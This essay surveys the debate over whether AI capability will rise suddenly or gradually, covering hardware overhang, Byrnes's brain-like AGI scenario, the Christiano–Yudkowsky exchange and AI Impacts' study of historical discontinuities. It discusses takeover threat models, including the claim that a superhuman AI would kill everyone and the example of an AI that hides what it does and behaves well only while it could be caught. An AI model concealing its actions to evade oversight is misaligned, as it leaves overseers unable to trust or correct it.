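In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Evolution repeated it across about 100 million similar units. There are dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

However, an idea that is short to describe can be very hard to discover. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to develop. Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely have to wait long for one simple idea, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody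 has proved despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof may turn out to be elegant.

In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano answers the argument from apes by saying that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, because these have little to do with a chimpanzee's success. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and constantly look for improvements, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. General ability would then start out weak and improve from there.

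Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it shows that AI may develop differently from hominids but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. He found it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a human. But he saw no reason for it to stay weak for years, since its developers could give it 100 times as much compute as soon as they realised what they had.

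Christiano's answer removes most of the analogy's force, because the human jump no longer shows that people looking for general intelligence would miss it until late, though it also doesn't show that they would find it early. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argued that simple changes of this kind very likely existed, and that the issue is whether people working on AI would overlook them. They might, for instance, overlook a change that made a system worse at everything its developers currently measure before making it better. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

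Individual brains may also explain less of the difference between humans and chimpanzees than they appear to. AI Impacts suggests that language and the sharing of inventions could explain much of it. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI on related grounds. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass knowledge on, it accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI models already learn from that accumulated knowledge, so they can't repeat the jump humans made when they began accumulating it.

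*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument from differences among humans. Einstein's brain did not need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's, yet he achieved vastly more, so small adjustments to an AI near that level might have equally large effects. But Einstein's achievements are a poor measure of how much more able he was, because a physicist only slightly ahead of the others still makes the discoveries first. A commenter on the essay added that abstract reasoning was probably of little use for most of human history, so evolution may have left easy improvements unused. AI developers deliberately train models for abstract reasoning, so they have less reason to miss them.

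Experience has supported the claim that intelligence is simple better than the claim that it will arrive suddenly. By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to produce systems that generalise, and by how fast they improved with more compute. He took this as evidence that he had been too close to Hanson's position in 2008. But he also concluded that if developers could scale a system to human level or beyond without self-improvement, it was more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. AI Impacts similarly argues that if people already have the simple algorithm, further progress depends largely on hardware, which would ordinarily make that progress continuous.

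### Computers that are ready before the method

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, arrived at the idea of a hardware overhang by criticising an older forecast. Several well-known authors had argued that more processing power than the brain has would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would probably need at most two more decades to write the software. From this they concluded that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

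The argument is weakest where it moves from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He and Shulman suspected that a shortage of ideas was limiting progress and that more staff would not fix it. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

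What happens when human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or ideas were holding it back. If hardware was the limit, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for copies, and further progress will depend on hardware growth. If ideas were the limit, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, so whoever finds the method can immediately run many copies, or a much larger or faster version. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early transition would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

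Suppose a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with some important capability, and a developer has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP available. The developer could do 500 such training runs at once, or a single run 500 times as large.

It could also do one training run and use the rest of the compute to run the trained model. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or to process about 5 trillion once trained. At ten tokens a second, 5 trillion tokens is roughly 16,000 years of continuous work. The rest of the budget, 499 times as much compute, would therefore provide about eight million years of work.

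An overhang's size depends on how late the method arrives. If affordable compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the method arrives *t* years after developers could first have run it, the overhang is *gᵗ*. If compute doubles every two years, as Moore's law is usually remembered, an overhang of 500 takes 18 years to build up. The largest training runs have recently grown by roughly 4x a year, and at that rate the same overhang takes only four and a half years.

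The overhang makes an existing jump larger, but it is harder to see how it could cause one. Developers will already have been using those computers to run something. If that was only slightly worse than the new AI, running 500 times as many copies of the new one will not change much. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to every computer at once but replaces a slightly inferior player on each. The argument therefore works only if the new method is much better than its predecessor, and one of the earlier arguments is needed to explain why it would be.

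Another difficulty is that researchers usually discover useful algorithms by experiment, and the experiments need compute too. Suppose that getting the method in the example right takes 300 full-sized trial runs. The search alone would then take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody could have completed it much earlier, and the method is far less overdue than it looks. Many of the trials would also have shown partial success. Small experiments can avoid much of this compute use, but they can miss innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

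But the overhang remains even when experiments take a lot of computation. AI Impacts considers the possibility that searching for a design takes much more computation than training it, which in turn takes much more than running it. A developer with enough computation for the search could then run an enormous number of copies almost as soon as it succeeded. The need for so much computation would make a breakthrough less surprising, because only well-equipped developers could look for one and they would see partial results on the way.

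The main constraint on AI progress has shifted over time between ideas and computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because researchers needed better ideas. After OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020, he would have known how to use it and would have asked for more. A researcher in that position no longer had an overhang, because his existing methods could use all the computing power he had.

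Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, this time with big computers. If he is right, developers once again need ideas more than chips, but now they own data centres full of chips. Those are the conditions that worried Shulman and Sandberg. But this is Sutskever's judgement, and his company depends on it. It also doesn't imply that any one idea will be decisive.

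Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the overhang to answer people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. A leading company that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

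The essay also uses Lindy's law to estimate how soon such a method might come. If *T* years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). Nine years after the transformer, that gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. These estimates are crude because they depend heavily on which past advance one counts from. The next paradigm also might not be enough for AGI.

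The same essay gives a reason to expect no jump. Companies have little motive to risk money on a new paradigm while the old one still turns compute into better results. If language models stopped improving, companies would try the proposals they already had, and progress would resume roughly where it left off. This would be true if the new method started out about as good as the old one, but Byrnes expects it to be far better from the start.

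### A brain on a gaming computer

Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He does not defend this belief in *Foom & Doom 1*, and thought events would settle the matter quite soon. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He expects a different kind of algorithm, one that learns the way the brain does, probably in 5 to 25 years.

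He estimates that a person could then train this AI to human level from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those models took a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer in the earlier example, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have enough compute for more than 100,000 such runs. He also estimates that going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years of research over the same stretch in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models.

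These numbers are small because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes thinks, keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. By the time it could do anything language models couldn't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems and would have little left to do to reach superintelligence.

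In terms of Bostrom's equation, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low throughout that last stretch, so intelligence would rise quickly even if the AI did no research on itself. Such research would only shorten an already short period. In Yudkowsky's 2008 position, by contrast, self-improvement caused most of the rise.

Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects a gradual transition to say what would slow progress after the new AI becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent, despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that would. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers for details of how the brain solves the same problem.

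Greenblatt thinks inefficiency would make the jump less sudden. The first version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain does to match top human experts, and removing that inefficiency would take time. Developers wouldn't wait for the finished algorithm, because the data centres to run earlier versions already exist. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big chunks of AI research. Developers would also combine the new method with language models, so its early gains would partly blend into the old trend.

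Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He says that a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it would only interfere with her learning. Greenblatt replied that developers only need to find some way to use human data, which doesn't have to involve copying by reflex. Combining learning methods has worked before, as when the first AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself.

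Byrnes and Greenblatt also drew different lessons from Go. Byrnes takes AlphaZero as evidence that an AI passes quickly from skilled human play to far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in compute raised such programs by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. On his figures, going from a skilled player to one far above the best human, a distance of 5.5 standard deviations, would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once it matches top humans. At that rate, the same distance would take about 38,000 times as much compute (10 to the power 5.5/1.2).

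If a developer has an overhang of 500 times the compute that a skilled-human AI needs, Greenblatt's estimate for Go implies that it could jump straight from skilled-human to superhuman level. At his lower rate, the same overhang would still add about 3.2 standard deviations. He puts the best human 2.5 standard deviations above the skilled one, so the resulting AI would be somewhat better than any person but well short of the superhuman level he had in mind. Even Greenblatt's sceptical estimates therefore allow for an unpleasant surprise if the method reaches skilled-human level while most of the compute is still unused, though he thinks developers would be using that compute long before then.

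Other participants argued about whether a brain can be nearly complete and still achieve nothing. One pointed out that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain must consist of many innovations that helped on their own, although one might account for most of the benefit. Another replied that engineers who copy a finished machine need not follow the order in which it developed. Steam engines evolved from cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

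That reply is good if people build AGI by copying the brain, but much weaker if they modify AI systems that already work. Byrnes's scenario depends on people copying the brain and on language models failing. It also depends on a compute estimate that he describes as a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes. Greenblatt rejects most of the scenario but still expects the transition to take only about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

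### Does a first attempt require a jump?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone. As Yudkowsky had argued in 2013, tests on weaker AI may not reveal how a stronger one will behave, and if engineers get the first dangerous one wrong, nobody will survive to try again.

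Will MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on effective altruism, objected in a review that the book's argument relies on a sudden, large leap in capability, which he considers unlikely. If AI improves in smaller steps, people can study each generation and use it to help make the next one safe. Clara Collier, who also criticized the book in a review, conceded in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had overstated how extreme a takeoff it requires. But she maintained that its scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

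The book's argument does not strictly need a jump. Even if AI improves smoothly, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. Its behaviour may differ from its predecessors' more than its abilities do. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing, which has a reason to behave well because it would otherwise get caught. An AI that can hide everything has no such reason, so people who tested the first would learn little about how the second would act.

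Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that lessons from earlier systems would fail on the first dangerous one is much more convincing if there is a jump. Many of the lessons will probably carry over if that system is one month's progress ahead of a system that people have studied closely, but few may if a new method puts it years ahead and it learns in a different way. Without a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the lessons would fail even over a small gap. Examples of AI that hides its intentions show that this could happen, but the book makes a stronger claim.

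In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps to its present trend. He added that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he was not arguing against one. A 10% chance of a jump could justify expensive precautions, but if catastrophe depends on a jump, it can be nearly certain only if the jump is too.

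## Why do sceptics expect many small steps?

Hanson was the best-known sceptic in 2008, but he expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes his forecast less relevant, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Christiano is now the main defender of gradual progress.

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached. In recent decades it has grown at 3 or 4%. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he does not claim that AI will stay weak or that the change will be leisurely. He described people who expect a fast takeoff as thinking that growth could go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of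 growth around 30% in between.

If he is right, people will have several years of obvious evidence before they face the most dangerous AI systems. He added that a few years may not be enough for anyone who has not prepared.

### Somebody builds the worse version first

Christiano argues that people will build many intermediate systems between present AI and the most powerful AI, as long as each one is worth building. Suppose a company raises $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised $5 billion to train an AI that would merely transform it, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. Somebody could likewise have built a cheaper, weaker system before the $5 billion one. Governments have a similar motive. A country that spent less, but earlier, could gain a large military advantage and use it to seize the bigger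 project before it finished.

Some people still expect a gap because they think general intelligence appears at a threshold. Christiano replied, as he did to the argument from apes, that developers would look for generality early and would accept a slow or expensive system to get it. He argued similarly that although companies take years to deploy present AI and would deploy very powerful AI quickly, there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time to deploy.

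Competition shortens the gaps between improvements. Suppose each research team finds one useful improvement a year on average, at random times. A field with one team has a 37% chance of going a whole year without progress. With 20 independent teams, the chance of going three months without progress is below 1%. But if all 20 teams follow the same plan and it fails, the extra teams hardly help.

Christiano accepts that his argument is weaker when few people are working on a problem. Until DeepMind took up Go, individual programmers had written some of the best Go programs. DeepMind assigned a whole team and far more computing power to it, so Christiano was not surprised that progress sped up. He thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion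 in a single year.

He thinks new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method takes the lead, so outsiders see a jump, but people in a large field notice it while it is still behind and start investing in it. He suggested that cars, for example, were bad for a long time before they replaced horses.

This is a good reason to expect small steps along any path that many people are following, but a much weaker one if only one group believes in the path. Yudkowsky later focused on that weakness.

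### How unequal are innovations?

Hanson has since based his argument on the sizes of innovations. If progress in a field comes from a great many discoveries, a project that makes one of them still needs all the others. A single discovery could put a project far ahead if a few discoveries supplied nearly all the progress.

Nobody can measure the value of most innovations directly, so Hanson used citations between research papers as a rough substitute. A few papers receive very many citations, while most receive hardly any. After adjusting for differences in the average, this distribution has much the same shape in nearly every academic field, and Hanson saw no sign that AI was an exception. He concluded that anyone who expects one discovery to dominate AI has to explain why AI should differ from every other field.

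A single discovery would dominate progress only if innovations were extremely unequal in value. If their value follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for very unequal quantities, and the best 1% of innovations supply 12% of the total value, the single best of 1,000 will typically supply about 2%. If the best 1% supplied 57%, the single best would supply about 13%, and whoever made it would still depend on other people for most of the progress.

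However, citations measure how many researchers found a paper worth mentioning, which is a weak measure of what a method can do. A paper that makes training a thousand times as efficient may not receive proportionally more citations than one that doubles efficiency. Citation data also leave out discoveries that nobody has made yet. Hanson's evidence makes a dominant insight unlikely, but how unlikely remains rather uncertain.

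### What happened in 38 other trends

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. They collected around ninety suggested examples, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then chose a measure that each invention might have changed. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, they used the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Historical data were scarce, so they often chose a measure because they could find figures for it.

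By 2020 the group had examined 38 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend a century or more ahead of the group's best extrapolation, and five that clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from the extrapolation by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too short, noisy or irregular for these departures to be remarkable. Of the 38 trends, 32% contained at least one clear jump of a century or more, and 53% contained a jump of some kind.

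Some of the largest jumps followed a long period of gradual progress. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But early planes flew only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when a plane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so sixteen years of improvement in planes showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once.

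Intercontinental missiles did the same in 1957, cutting the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out extremely fast to cover the distance. The jump could not have been predicted from past weapons delivery times, but Grace notes that people who followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted it.

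Other jumps happened because somebody wanted something unusual. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was around one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun much earlier if anybody had thought it worthwhile. The first transatlantic telegraph cable looks like an equally dramatic jump in delivery time only for short messages, such as one of 140 characters. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

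These cases support Christiano in one respect. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Most buyers care about a product's overall value, but an engineer with an unusual goal can improve one feature at the expense of the rest. But Grace left open whether jumps become rarer as people put more effort into improving something.

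### A bomb and a medicine

Over about a thousand years, people raised the power of explosives from half that of the same weight of TNT to twice that of TNT, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. (AI Impacts' own extrapolations reach about 7,000 years.)

Physicists had recently discovered fission, a source of energy far more concentrated than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a nuclear bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the American government spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on it. Christiano's reasoning fails here because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material. A government that spent half as much would have had some uranium but no explosion. Although the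 explosion was sudden and secrecy hid the project from the public, the work was gradual because the large industrial plants needed to produce the uranium and plutonium took years to build.

Syphilis treatment was already improving very quickly when penicillin arrived. AI Impacts chose syphilis as a test because penicillin was so important in treating it, but found no sudden fall in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have used penicillin widely. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked almost as well on the patients who took it. Penicillin's great advantage was that it was far less unpleasant, so more patients would accept treatment. Shortly before these drugs, doctors were still giving patients mercury, and some had begun deliberately infecting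 them with malaria.

People found a worse version of penicillin worth using, but there was no such version of the nuclear bomb. Current AI looks much more like penicillin, since millions of people use language models that make many mistakes. Yudkowsky and Byrnes believe the most dangerous abilities require something that weaker systems lack entirely, which would make AI more like the bomb.

Eli Whitney, the inventor famous for the cotton gin, may not have made the biggest leap in its development. AI Impacts estimated that his gin was moderately ahead of trend, though the data are poor. Two obscure earlier gins seem to have been much further ahead, perhaps only because records of the machines between them are missing. American cotton production grew just as rapidly before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

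### What base rate does this support?

In the study, a trend had a clear jump worth a century or more of progress about once in a thousand years on average. That is a 0.1% chance per year, or about 2% over 20 years. But these jumps were so large that they made up about 14% of all the progress in the trends.

The 2% is the chance that a trend will jump in the next 20 years. The 14% is the chance that AI will pass a particular level of capability in a jump, such as the level at which it can do research as well as people, if it is going to pass that level at all. The second number is higher because a big jump covers many levels at once. If a staircase has 86 steps of one inch and a single step of 14 inches, only one step in 87 is large, but a mark painted at a random height has a 14% chance of falling on it. The 14% is therefore the better starting point for people who worry about AI passing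 a dangerous threshold.

Both numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the group largely investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, as AI Impacts (2015) acknowledges. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large jump as an upper bound at best. Four of the ten largest events also came from three closely related records for crossing the Atlantic, so they are hardly independent evidence. But researchers can't identify a jump where data are missing, and they have much less data from before 1800. Grace at first thought jumps were rare because so many suggested jumps turned out to be wrong, but she raised her estimate after the group found jumps where it hadn't been looking for them.

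A reader of the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies he considered a random enough sample, from ceramics to roller coasters. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big jump at some point. These were quick judgements without measured trends, and people disputed several of them. He listed the type of transistor behind modern chips as a possible big jump, but the growth in computation per dollar barely changed when engineers invented it in 1959, according to the economist William Nordhaus's figures. The 24% also counts jumps at any point in a technology's history, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be smaller.

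A third limitation, which matters more for AI, is that AI Impacts did not work out how often jumps of less than ten years' progress happen, though these matter for AI safety too. The study did find that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

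### Steamships and algorithms

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked during the 2021 exchange why any of this should matter. He argued that whether an undiscovered algorithm could let ordinary computers reason as well as a scientist is a fact about the physical world, and that a world with such an algorithm need not have longer bridges or larger steamships than one without it. Yudkowsky compared the sceptics to early humans studying how high various animals can fly to estimate the chance that one will leave the atmosphere.

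Carl Shulman, who had helped develop the hardware-overhang argument in 2010, defended the statistics on the grounds that they describe the ideas and technologies people have explored so far, including those in computer science. When thousands or millions of people contribute, a single idea has rarely been large enough to stand out from the total. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added that comparing bridges with AI requires only that people try hard to improve both.

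Shulman and Cotra have the stronger argument when all we know about a technology is that many people are working on it. In that case, we should expect small steps. But Bensinger is right that specific knowledge about AI should soon outweigh the average for other technologies, such as bridges. For example, a physicist in 1940 who understood chain reactions would have been foolish to forecast the atomic bomb from the history of dynamite.

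Shulman's stronger argument started from his expectation that AI progress would accelerate enormously once AI systems could do much of the research, even without a breakthrough. Yudkowsky's scenario adds an algorithmic leap, of a kind almost unknown in computer science, just as this acceleration begins. Shulman called the leap a "separate, additional miracle" and thought it should make the whole scenario much less likely.

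How much less likely a leap makes the scenario depends on whether the leap and the acceleration are independent. If they were, a rare leap would have to fall in the same year as the acceleration by coincidence, which would be extremely unlikely. But a leap could itself carry AI past the level at which it speeds up research. Shulman allowed for this, saying that AI is disproportionately likely to pass any given milestone during an unusually fast stretch of progress, but would probably still pass it at another time. The 14% from the AI Impacts study is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a leap is involved. It would make the scenario with a leap about one-seventh as likely as the acceleration alone, a large reduction that still leaves far too much risk to ignore. Yudkowsky did not offer an alternative rate. He thought counting past jumps was the wrong way to predict an event like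 this.

### First flights and secrets

The participants disagreed about the Wright brothers because they disagreed about whether AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight. Yudkowsky expects the arrival of AGI to resemble the first flight, and he compares present AI to the ships and trains that came before. Nobody could have predicted the Wright Flyer by adding up spending on travel. Cotra explained that Christiano thinks the first flight has already happened, and she compared it to AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The first plane barely affected travel, and airliners took decades of investment. On this view, AI would also become important through years of improvement to existing methods.

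The progress of language models since 2021 supports Cotra's comparison, because developers have obtained far more general abilities by improving methods that existed then. A different kind of AI that nobody has yet made work remains possible. Progress like that of airliners could also still include some jumps. The transatlantic record jumped in 1919, sixteen years after the first flight, while people were openly improving planes.

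Yudkowsky also borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but hardly anyone knows. Christiano's argument holds only if there are no large secrets about how to build AGI. Otherwise one group could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought such secrets were common in the history of technology. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, he said, plenty of companies were investing in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build anything like it. He also knew of no earlier company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

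Christiano agreed that sudden breakthroughs happen but expected them to become rarer as more money went into AI. He thought that by the time AGI was close, companies would have spent trillions of dollars and would already have tried the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered that spending helps only if it funds the right research. Christiano never fully dealt with this objection, which has force because money tends to follow methods that already work. But the objection applies mainly to unfashionable approaches, so Christiano's argument is strong if AGI comes from a method that every large company is pursuing.

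One of Christiano's forecasts shows that markets can close gaps more slowly than his argument suggests. In September 2021 he said that the chipmaker Nvidia was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, and guessed that rivals would soon erode its lead. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. Instead, Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies by selling chips for AI. This is evidence that a leader can stay ahead in a crowded market for years, though it doesn't show that anyone is likely to leap ahead in the first place.

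In late October 2021, while the exchange was still going on, researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, published EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games. After two hours of play per game, its average score was nearly twice that of human testers and more than twice that of the previous best program on the same test. It did about as well as a DeepMind program from the previous decade had done with 500 times as much play.

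EfficientZero was an algorithmic jump in how much a program can learn from little experience. It came from a few changes to an existing DeepMind program, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small addition can bring a large gain. However, few groups were competing to learn Atari games quickly, and companies earned little from it, so Christiano's argument also allows for such a jump. If sceptics explain every jump by saying that too few people were trying, they need to specify beforehand how many would be enough. Christiano did this only roughly, saying that it becomes hard to pull ahead of rivals once they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

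### A smooth economy and a sudden machine

Christiano stated his prediction in terms of world output, which Yudkowsky thought was the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, never doubling within four years, until an AI killed everybody. He argued that institutions would keep economic growth smooth however fast AI advanced. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day, and the rest of the wait is for testing and approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly bring it to patients sooner. Similarly, a company with software good enough for a truly self-driving car might still be waiting for regulators when the same technology ended the world.

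If AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and a new method makes it ten times as valuable overnight, world output rises by only 0.9%. Economists could easily mistake that for ordinary growth in a good year, so a smooth growth rate is very weak evidence against an abrupt technical change.

Christiano answered that governments don't restrict everything everywhere. Companies would want AI for factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and some countries would let them use it. He also suggested measuring other things, such as how quickly the compute needed for a given task was falling. Yudkowsky found that interesting but doubted it was related to the events he feared. He added that the decisive method might not bring a big jump on existing tests, but might work much better on tasks few people were paying attention to.

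Yudkowsky is right about economic output, but his reply makes his own view very hard to test. If a decisive breakthrough can arrive without first affecting income, growth or existing benchmarks, nothing observed before it counts strongly against his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted crazy things at the end and nothing unusual before. Yudkowsky replied that both of them thought their views fitted the present world, so both expected ordinary trends to continue in the near term. Cotra proposed that they bet on whether a collection of benchmarks would rise above trend, but Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on the terms.

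Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Since Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, the result should roughly double the odds in favour of his view. It is better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps, because fast but steady progress would have produced the same score.

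AI revenue gives some evidence against a sudden takeoff. Suppose someone who expected one thought that yearly AI revenue just beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Revenue has since passed $10 billion a year without a takeoff, which rules out three of the six factors of ten in that range. Christiano's view implied that revenue would get at least this far, so the odds of a sudden takeoff should be about half what they were. His own estimate of one in three would fall to one in five. Yudkowsky never committed to such a range, and in 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal ten years later and AGI had still not arrived.

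## Has progress in AI algorithms come in jumps?

Bensinger wanted facts about AI rather than bridges. Researchers have collected some by measuring how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same performance.

Some researchers study algorithmic progress using models that companies and universities have already trained. These models span many years and include some very large ones, but they differ in data, size and developer as well as in method. Other researchers train models themselves and change one thing at a time. This isolates the effect of the method, but it costs so much that they have to use small models.

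### Six fields before deep learning took over

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that algorithms had improved mostly in small steps, which formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. It covered chess and Go programs, physics simulations, programs that factor large numbers, SAT solvers (which look for a way to make a logical formula true), mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) and some forms of machine learning. Gains from algorithms in these fields had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. That is more modest than the claim made in 2010 by a council of scientists advising the American president, quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, that performance gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

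MIRI published the data to inform the debate about an intelligence explosion, and the data favour Hanson's side. But a jump worth six months of progress could easily disappear in noisy records that show a trend only over years. The choice of fields also affects the result. AI Impacts notes that people drew attention to mixed integer programming only after it had improved a great deal, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

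Machine learning, the field that now matters most, gave the least useful evidence. Percentage accuracy had improved more and more slowly for decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The data end in 2013, just as deep learning was becoming the dominant approach.

Later researchers measured progress in computer vision by how much less compute was needed to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x, with an 80% interval from about 1.8x to 6x, according to the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. These are average rates, so they don't show whether the gains came steadily or in jumps.

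### A curve that is smooth by assumption

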